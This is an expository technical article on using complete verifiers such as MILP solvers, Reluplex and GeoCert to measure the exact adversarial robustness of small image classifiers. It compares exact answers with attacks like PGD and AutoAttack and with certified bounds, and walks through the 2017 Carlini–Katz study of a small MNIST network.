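# Exact verification as a tool for measuring adversarial robustness

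## Attacks, certificates and exact answers

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. Neural networks that recognise images very well can have almost none. Researchers usually estimate robustness by attacking a network and counting how often the attack works, but a better attack might work more often. For small networks, a program called a complete verifier can give an exact answer. Given enough time, it either proves that no change up to a set size makes the network misclassify an input, or finds a change that does. In about 2017, researchers began using complete verifiers to measure how robust networks are and how inaccurate the faster methods are.

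### Small changes to an image

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The network computes the logits through layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, which makes an exact search possible. Most of the measurements use two image collections, MNIST, which holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

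Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that for every network and image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Measuring robustness requires a more precise definition. Given an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ with valid pixel values that lies within a distance ε of x and that the network does not label y. The distance ε is called the perturbation limit.

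The distance between two images depends on the norm used to measure it. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.1 gives a distance of 78.4 in l1, 2.8 in l2 and 0.1 in l∞. Turning one black pixel fully white gives a distance of 1 in all three. An l∞ limit therefore allows small changes across the whole image but not a large change to one spot. The l∞ norm is the most common choice, and under it ε is the most that any pixel may change. Typical limits are 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit colour value.

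### Two quantities to measure

The first quantity belongs to a single input. Its minimal adversarial distortion, written ρ(x) here, is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example:

ρ(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, over all valid x′ that the network does not label y.

An input the network already misclassifies has ρ(x) = 0. Szegedy and colleagues posed a version of this minimisation in 2013, said it was hard to solve exactly, and used an approximation. Any approximate method that returns a genuine adversarial example gives an upper bound on ρ(x), since a closer one may exist.

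The other quantity, exact robust accuracy, belongs to a network and a test set. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within ε. An input passes exactly when its nearest adversarial example lies beyond the limit, so

exact robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with ρ(x) > ε.

The minimal distortions of all test inputs therefore determine the robust accuracy at every ε. Suppose five images have minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30. Ordinary accuracy, at ε = 0, is 80%. Robust accuracy is 40% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.2. Robust accuracy at one ε does not determine the minimal distortions, because it only counts the images on each side of that limit. But *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that repeated queries can recover them. Each query checks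 an image at one ε and halves the interval in which its minimal distortion must lie. Ten queries per image narrow the interval about a thousandfold, while robust accuracy at one ε needs only one query per image.

### Attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Anyone who has the network's weights can compute how its loss, a number that grows as the network becomes more wrong, responds to each pixel. PGD starts from a random point within ε of the original image, moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far:

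xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the pulling back. It repeats this many times and may begin again from other random points. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had proposed a fast method that takes a single step of this kind. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They also conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist, and no number of restarts can rule those out.

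Mądry and colleagues used the same attack as a way of training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the limit:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the maximum running over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum quickly, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. At each step, the program attacks the current network and trains it on the resulting images. Their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Still using adversarial training, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 73.71% at ε = 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with a much larger network and 500 million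 training samples. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. However, PGD can miss the worst change, so adversarial training reduces an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. Its main rival, certified training, reduces an overestimate, which makes safety easier to prove afterwards.

The 73.71% comes from AutoAttack, the standard test for such claims, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and differ in the loss they try to increase, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one searches at random without using gradients. The variety matters because a network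 can resist one attack and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the first version of PGD but 0% against the second. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

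### Proofs, and the order of the three accuracies

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that input, because anyone can feed the altered image to the network and see the wrong label. If the attack fails, the network may be robust on that input, or it may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

An incomplete verifier has the opposite limitation. An input is safe if the margin by which the best wrong logit exceeds the correct one stays below zero for every allowed change. Finding the largest margin exactly is hard, so an incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation, and computes the largest margin there. If that margin is negative, the input is safe. If it is positive, the verifier cannot decide, because the output that produced it may be one the network can never produce. A complete verifier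 works with the exact set and divides the problem into cases until it has settled each one, so it can produce either a proof or an adversarial example. Both kinds of verifier must be sound, which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines as never certifying a false property.

From this follows an ordering that holds for any network, test set and ε:

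certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a verifier has proved safe. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after the attacks. An invented test set of 100 images shows how these two measures and exact robust accuracy differ.

| Images | Attack | Incomplete verifier | Complete verifier |
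|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wrong before any change | no proof | wrong before any change |
| 10 | adversarial example | no proof | adversarial example |
| 5 | finds nothing | no proof | adversarial example |
| 11 | finds nothing | no proof | proof of safety |
| 70 | finds nothing | proof of safety | proof of safety |

The network still classifies 86 of the 100 images correctly under attack, so its empirical robust accuracy is 86%. The incomplete verifier certifies 70%. These figures only bound the true robust accuracy, which the complete verifier finds to be 81%. The attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by five percentage points, and the incomplete verifier underestimated it by eleven.

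In practice, a complete verifier runs under a time limit because search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues note that it then behaves like an incomplete verifier, resolving only some of the queries. If it proves nine of the 16 images in doubt safe, finds adversarial examples for four and runs out of time on three, robust accuracy lies between 79% and 82%, still a far narrower range than 70% to 86%.

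Papers do not always use these names the same way. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same ordering but uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, which is at the other end of the interval. Papers on certified training commonly report both ends for each network. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy.

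### Why anyone wanted exact answers

The demand for exact verification came from a series of failed defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them seemed robust because their gradients were misleading or useless for guiding an attack. Attacks adapted to this problem broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Such failures are likely because, as the paper points out, a defender has to show that no attack can work, while a critic needs to find only one that does.

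Researchers kept breaking defenses even after inventors began testing them more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried attacks adapted to each one. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, which is a reason to treat even AutoAttack's figures as upper limits on robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, reported that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Adversarial training is the main defense that has held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, though only against the kind of change the network was trained to resist.

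Surviving known attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, since the next attack may succeed. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) proposed applying the defense to a network small enough for a complete verifier and measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example with and without the defense. If the distance grows, the defense has made that network harder to fool for every attack, including those not yet invented. This guarantee covers only the small network, and it remains an inference that the defense does as much for a large one.

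### What an exact answer leaves out

A proof covers only changes within one limit under one norm. Moving a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixel values by far more than 0.1, so a proof at ε = 0.1 under the l∞ norm does not cover it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that real attackers seldom keep to small changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match will crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past an automatic filter, and viewers will tolerate the result. In other cases, the attacker does not have to start from a given image and may submit anything that looks plausible. A complete verifier can handle some other kinds of change if linear constraints can describe them, but deciding which changes should count is harder.

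Exact robust accuracy is also exact only for the test images. It estimates robust accuracy on new images from the same distribution, with a sampling error of about four percentage points for the 81% in the example above, or about 0.4 points if the test set had 10,000 images. It is no guide to robust accuracy on images from a different distribution.

The remaining gap is that the definition assumes a change within ε leaves the correct label the same, which is false for large ε. At an l∞ limit of 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust there for more than one class. The assumption also fails at smaller ε. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by hand within ε = 0.4, and people changed their label for 88% of them; within 0.3, the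 share was 26%. A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 agreed with people on 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof was valid, but the network was wrong because it kept the original label after the correct one had changed.

The opposite error is to count an adversarial example against a network whose answer is defensible. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, and judged that the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of the altered images. They estimated that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on the whole attacked test set. The estimate relies on three raters, all members of the research team, and assumes that people would get right every image that the network got right. Still, it suggests that 100% is the wrong standard at ε = 8/255. A change of that size is also visible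 to people, who picked out the altered images more than 80% of the time in the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025).

A smaller ε reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues inspected by hand the adversarial examples that a complete verifier returned at ε = 0.03 for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. They judged the network's supposedly wrong answer reasonable in about 13% of the MNIST cases and 6% of the CIFAR-10 cases. They suggest that the MNIST rate is higher because many handwritten digits already resemble more than one label.

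## How a complete verifier finds the smallest adversarial change

A complete verifier can find an input's minimal adversarial distortion in two ways. It can check whether an adversarial example lies within a given distance of the input, repeating the check for different distances, or it can solve a single optimisation problem that minimises the distance. A network small enough to solve by hand shows how both work and why methods that need less computation can miss the minimum.

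### A network with one input

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x between −1 and 1 and contains one ReLU. Write m(x) for the lead of the correct logit over the best wrong one, and let

m(x) = 1 − 2x − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.1).

The classifier is right while m(x) is positive. The original input is x = 0, where the lead is 1. The ReLU is either off (its output is 0) or on (its output equals its input), and in each case the lead is a straight line:

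- ReLU off, x ≥ −0.1: m(x) = 1 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 0.5.
- ReLU on, x ≤ −0.1: m(x) = 1.8 + 6x, which reaches zero at x = −0.3.

The nearest adversarial example is therefore −0.3, and the minimal distortion is 0.3. With only one input, the l1, l2 and l∞ distances are the same.

A gradient attack that starts from 0 gets a different answer. At 0 the lead falls as x increases, so the attack moves right and first changes the label at 0.5. To the left, the lead climbs to 1.2 at x = −0.1 before it drops steeply. Carlini and colleagues saw the same thing on a real digit classifier. Where their attack did worst, gradient descent had begun by moving away from the nearest adversarial example.

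PGD's random starting point helps only some of the time. At ε = 0.35, a run that starts to the left of −0.1 moves down to −0.35 and succeeds, while one that starts to the right ends at 0.35, where the lead is still 0.3, and fails. The successful starting points cover 0.25 of an interval 0.70 long, so one random start works about 36% of the time. Tjeng and colleagues state the general rule that the success rate equals the share of the allowed region from which descent leads to an adversarial example. At least one of ten restarts would almost always succeed here, but for an image with hundreds of pixels, that share can be so small that restarts hardly help.

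Interval arithmetic, one of the cheapest incomplete methods, errs in the other direction. It works out a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it. If x lies within ε of 0, then 2x is at most 2ε, and for ε above 0.1 the ReLU's output is at most ε − 0.1. The lead is therefore at least

1 − 2ε − 8(ε − 0.1) = 1.8 − 10ε,

which proves safety only for ε below 0.18. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst value of x twice. The term 2x is largest at x = ε and the ReLU's output is largest at x = −ε, and no input can be in both places. Together, the attack and interval arithmetic place the minimal distortion somewhere between 0.18 and 0.5.

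### Halving the interval

Carlini and colleagues ran the halving search with Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). For each search they kept two numbers, the largest distance that Reluplex had proved safe and the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far. The lower number started at 0, and the upper one came from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that tries to make the distance small. Reluplex then repeatedly checked the midpoint between them. A proof of safety raised the lower number and an adversarial example reduced the upper one, until the two were less than 0.001 apart.

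In the one-input network, the search starts with the attack's result of 0.5. At each limit, the verifier finds the smallest lead in each of the ReLU's two states.

| Limit tested | Smallest lead, ReLU off | Smallest lead, ReLU on | Answer | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | safe | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.45 | unsafe | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.375 | −0.075 | unsafe | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
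| 0.28125 | 0.4375 | 0.1125 | safe | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Five more queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001 wide. The search can go faster if the verifier happens to return a close adversarial example. If it had returned x = −0.32 at the second query, the upper end could have dropped to 0.32.

Carlini and colleagues aimed each search at one wrong label. With ten classes, an image needs nine searches, and its minimal distortion is the smallest of the nine results.

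A good attack saves time because halving the initial distance removes one query. It also avoids some of the slowest queries. Katz and colleagues tested a network for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs. For one input, proving safety took 6 seconds at a limit of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex needed 609 seconds to prove safety at 0.025 but only 24 seconds to find an adversarial example at 0.05. Queries just below the minimal distortion can thus be among the slowest, and halving leads to them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses this kind of search to assemble 690 suitable problems for comparing verifiers. It tunes the limit for each image by halving and checks how many cases the verifier explores.

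### Several queries at once

Ordinary halving must wait for each answer before choosing the next limit, so one slow query delays the whole search. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead ran k queries in parallel, at limits that divide the remaining interval into k + 1 equal parts. With k = 2, the one-input search would begin at 0.167 and 0.333. One answer can make another query redundant, because a proof of robustness at the larger limit also covers the smaller one, and an adversarial example within the smaller limit is also within the larger. The program then stops the redundant query and starts new ones in the remaining interval.

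Their search tests only the limits 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.399, and returns the critical ε, the largest of these at which the verifier proved the input safe. For the one-input network that would be 0.299, just under the minimal distortion of 0.3. The critical ε can be much further below the minimal distortion when queries run out of time or memory. If the verifier proves safety at 0.101, finds an adversarial example at 0.141 and settles none of the limits in between, the critical ε is 0.101, but the minimal distortion may be anywhere between 0.101 and 0.141.

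Bosman and colleagues compared five values of k on training images for twelve MNIST networks, with an hour allowed per query. The averages for one image and one network were:

| Queries in parallel (k) | Queries used | Processor time (hours) | Waiting time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

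Every k gave the same critical ε values. Eight parallel queries gave the shortest wait but used almost three times as much processor time as ordinary halving. Sixteen took longer, and Bosman and colleagues point out that each query had less memory as k rose. The parallel search is most useful for getting answers on a few images quickly. For a whole test set, running ordinary halving on different images in parallel makes the best use of a fixed number of processors.

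### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

To answer these queries exactly, Tjeng and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The network's weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated.

Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If u is at most 0, the ReLU stays off and y = 0. If l is at least 0, it stays on and y = z. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

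- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Together with the first, this gives y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. The four constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Only unstable ReLUs need a binary variable. In the one-input network, the ReLU is stable for ε up to 0.1 and unstable for larger ε.

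Tight bounds show that more ReLUs are stable and help the solver with the rest, but they take time to compute. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve a linear program for a tighter bound only when interval arithmetic cannot show that a ReLU is stable. On one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, their full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images rather than only those within ε of the original, and more than an hour when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|.

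The same encoding also yields an incomplete method. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The allowed pairs (z, y) then fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the method is called the triangle relaxation.

For the one-input network, the triangle relaxation puts the smallest lead at 1 − 2ε or 1.8 − 6ε, whichever is lower, so it proves safety for every ε below 0.3, which is the exact threshold. It finds the exact threshold here because the top edge of the triangle meets the true ReLU at both ends, z = l and z = u, and with one input and one ReLU the smallest relaxed lead always falls at one of those ends. In a network with many inputs and layers, the smallest relaxed lead usually falls at a point the network cannot reach, and the proof can fail for an input that is safe.

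### Minimising the distance directly

Once the network is in this form, no series of queries is necessary. The solver can look for the closest valid input x′ that satisfies the network's constraints and gets a wrong label. Tjeng and colleagues give an objective for each of the three norms, where j runs over the pixels:

- **l∞:** minimise e, with e ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and e ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every j.
- **l1:** minimise the sum of the dⱼ, with dⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and dⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every j.
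- **l2:** minimise the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)².

The constraints for l∞ and l1 only require e and dⱼ to be at least as large as the absolute changes. Minimisation then lowers e to the largest of these changes and each dⱼ to the absolute change in input j. None of the three objectives needs another integer variable, though l2 requires a solver that can handle squared terms. The l1 objective is harder to use with Reluplex because Carlini and colleagues had to write each absolute value as |t| = ReLU(2t) − t, which added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed the search.

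With more than two classes, an input counts as mislabeled when the largest wrong logit is at least as large as the correct one. Tjeng and colleagues add more 0-or-1 variables to select the largest wrong logit. A single problem can then cover all the wrong labels, and it can leave out any label whose logit is provably never the largest.

For the one-input network, the complete problem is to minimise e subject to e ≥ x, e ≥ −x, the four ReLU constraints with z = −x − 0.1, and 1 − 2x − 8y ≤ 0. The attack has already found an adversarial example at 0.5, so the solver only has to consider x between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives z the bounds l = −0.6 and u = 0.4.

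The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets a take any value from 0 to 1 and solves this relaxed problem, whose answer can never exceed the true minimum. Here the answer is 0, because at x = 0 the relaxed problem allows a = 0.5 and y = 0.2, which makes the lead negative even though the real ReLU outputs 0 there. A lower bound of 0 is uninformative, so the solver splits the problem in two, fixing a at 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. The closest adversarial example is at distance 0.5 when a = 0 and 0.3 when a = 1. Both branches are exact, so the true minimum is 0.3.

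The relaxation did not help at the start of this search, yet it can prove the input safe at 0.25 without any split. The difference comes from the bounds l and u, which in a direct search must hold everywhere the answer might be. Each query in a halving search can use tighter bounds for its own limit. However, a direct search avoids repeating work across queries. If it runs out of time, its best relaxed bound is still a distance within which the input is safe, and its best solution so far is still an adversarial example. These partial results and the exact answer all assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers round.

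### Two other exact searches

In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn a yes-or-no verifier into one that minimises. They modified Marabou, which is based on the Reluplex algorithm, to create MarabouOpt. Marabou splits on one ReLU at a time and stops at the first adversarial example. MarabouOpt records the distance to that example and continues, skipping any branch whose relaxation shows that it contains no closer one. In the one-input network, if MarabouOpt tries the "on" branch first and finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3, it can skip the "off" branch once the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5 there.

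Direct minimisation did not always beat repeated queries when Strong and colleagues compared them, giving each search two hours. On 225 searches with aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each changing a single input, MarabouOpt solved 174, against 138 for Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier and 123 for halving with unmodified Marabou. On 200 searches with MNIST networks, MarabouOpt solved 14, halving 29 and the MILP verifier 61. Strong and colleagues were surprised that halving won on some problems and did not establish why. For images, at least, their results favour direct minimisation with a MILP, though all three methods failed on most of the MNIST searches.

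*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which searches outward from the input. Each on/off pattern of the ReLUs corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, within which the network is linear. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input, lists that region's sides in order of distance from the input, and takes the nearest. If the label changes there, the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert adds the sides of the region beyond to the list and again takes the nearest.

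The one-input network has two regions, which meet at −0.1. GeoCert's list starts with this border, at distance 0.1, and a label change at distance 0.5. GeoCert crosses the border and finds another label change at −0.3. This is now the nearest item on the list, so the search stops with an answer of 0.3. At every step, the network is proved safe up to the distance of the nearest item, so an unfinished search still gives a valid lower bound. The version that Jordan and colleagues tested also uses a limit on how fast the logits can change, so it can start from a useful bound and skip regions where the label cannot change nearby.

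On two small networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, GeoCert and a MILP verifier returned the same average distances under both l2 and l∞. The MILP verifier was faster every time. In the most extreme case, it took 0.7 seconds and GeoCert took 4.0. On a somewhat larger network, neither could finish within five minutes, but GeoCert proved better lower bounds for all the images tried. For one image, its lower bound on the l2 distance was 2.25, compared with 2.0 for the MILP verifier. This comparison favors GeoCert because the MILP verifier tested only limits of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have returned a bound between 2 and 4.

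### How hard the problem is

A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check an adversarial example by running the network, but a fast method for deciding every such question would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many famously hard problems. The proof uses one of them, 3-SAT, which is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways. For any such list, they showed how to build a ReLU network that violates the property exactly when a solution exists.

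*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the opposite question, whether an input is robust, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A "no" answer can be checked quickly, since one adversarial example is enough, but a proof of robustness may be very long.

The ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them, it reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. A problem with few inputs can still be hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a list of true-or-false choices in the digits of a single input number and proves that verification stays hard even for very narrow networks. The example above also has a single input, but it is easy because it has only one ReLU.

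NP-completeness does not show that exponential time is unavoidable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would imply that, but OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The hypothesis held that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, and so whether a fast method exists for every network. The refutation does not make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any problem that could fit in a computer's memory.

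The search usually examines far fewer than 2ⁿ patterns, because fixing one ReLU tightens the bounds on others. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that the bounds often fixed the rest of the ReLUs after Reluplex had split on about a tenth of them. Some of their queries still timed out.

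## Ninety exact searches on a small digit classifier

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill ran the halving search on a real digit classifier to learn how close a good attack comes to the nearest adversarial example, and whether adversarial training really moves that example further away. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, calls theirs the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness. Carlini and his colleagues first released the study as *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (2017) and later revised it as *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, keeping the measurements but changing some of the claims.

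### The networks and the searches

Carlini and colleagues judged that nobody could soundly verify more than a few hundred units at the time, so they trained a small MNIST classifier with three layers of 24 ReLUs each. It had about 20,000 weights, nearly all of them between the pixels and the first layer, and labelled 97% of images correctly. The much larger MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% with ordinary training.

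The second network had the same design, but Carlini and colleagues trained it adversarially, using the method of Mądry and colleagues. They reported neither the ε used in training nor the network's accuracy. The accuracy matters because a network can gain robustness by giving up accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, which no attack can change. That did not happen here, since the attack could make the network give each of the ten test images every wrong label. The network may still have lost some accuracy. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023), small MNIST networks had accuracies between 90% and 96% after ordinary training and between 85% and 94% after adversarial training.

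Carlini and colleagues picked ten test images, one of each digit, and paired each with the nine wrong labels. For each of the 90 pairs, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network give that label. They did this for both networks and under both the l∞ and l1 norms, for a total of 360 searches.

Each search started from the result of Carlini and Wagner's attack. To turn image x into label t, it uses gradient descent to

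minimise ‖x′ − x‖ + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 ).

Here Zᵢ is the logit for label i. The term g measures how far the target's logit is below the largest of the others, and it drops to zero once the target's logit is the largest, leaving only the distance to minimize. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target label compared with keeping the distance small. Carlini and Wagner had designed the attack for the l2 norm, and the study adapted it to the other two norms.

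Reluplex started from the attack's results and finished 189 of the 360 searches within the time limit. The study does not give the length of that limit. The table covers only the finished searches.

| Network | Norm | Finished, of 90 | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
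| Adversarially trained | l∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

### How close the attack came

Under the l∞ norm, the closest adversarial example was on average 11.6% closer than the one the attack found, on both networks. Carlini and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind often produce nearly optimal results. They set aside the l1 searches on the ordinary network because only six had finished. In their closing summary, they write that the attack comes within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum, which appears to be the same gap measured relative to the optimum instead of the attack's distance. If the optimum is 11.6% below the attack's distance, the attack's distance is 13% above the optimum.

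The average covers the easier searches. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the 38 searches that finished and about 0.078, inferred from the reported averages, for the 52 that did not. How far the attack was from the optimum in those 52 is unknown.

Many of the attack's misses were also larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's result, even on a network this small. If an image has an adversarial example at distance 0.06 and the attack finds only one at 0.10, anyone relying on the attack would wrongly count that image as robust at every ε in between.

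These misses tended to be proportionally larger on the least robust images, those with the closest adversarial examples. The last column of the table averages the percentage reductions of the individual searches. For the adversarially trained network under l1, that average is 6.3%, but the mean distance fell by only 1.2%, from 6.44 to 6.36. The two figures can differ this much only if the searches with short distances had larger percentage reductions.

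Carlini and colleagues traced the misses to gradient descent settling in a local minimum, a point better than any close to it but not the best overall. They tested this by moving the original image slightly towards the true optimum and starting the attack from there. The attack then found the optimum or, in the more cautious wording of the study's first version, found it much more often. The attack's loss function and step size were therefore good enough, and the misses came from its starting point. An attacker cannot use this remedy without already knowing the optimum.

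Carlini and colleagues report in the revised version that using random steps instead did not help much. This is probably because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. A random step typically moves the image only about 1/28 of the step's length along the line to the optimum (28 is the square root of 784), and it is as likely to move away from the optimum as towards it.

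Mądry and colleagues conjectured, based on 100,000 random restarts per image, that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD. Carlini and colleagues thought their own results strengthened this conjecture and justified using gradient attacks in adversarial training. For the searches that finished, they are right on average, because the exact minimum is only 12% closer and no other attack, with or without gradients, can gain more than that on average. But the attack sometimes missed the minimum by a lot, and these cases are examples of what Mądry and colleagues could not rule out, a better adversarial example that random starts seldom reach.

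When the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for many other labels of the same image. The clearest case was the image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, where the exact l∞ distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. Trying every target label does not solve this, because if all nine exact distances are at least 21% shorter than the attack's, even the closest of the attack's nine results is at least 27% further from the image than its true nearest adversarial example.

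### What adversarial training changed

To judge adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues used the 35 l∞ searches that had finished on both networks. The mean exact distance was 0.039 on the ordinary network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one. On average, an attacker needed to be able to change each pixel by up to about 42 8-bit grey levels instead of 10.

The study describes this as an improvement of 423%, but that is the ratio of the two mean distances, 0.165 / 0.039 = 4.23, written as a percentage. The actual increase is 323%. The ratio also depends on which searches are included, and it falls to 3.3 if the unfinished ones are counted at the closest distance found.

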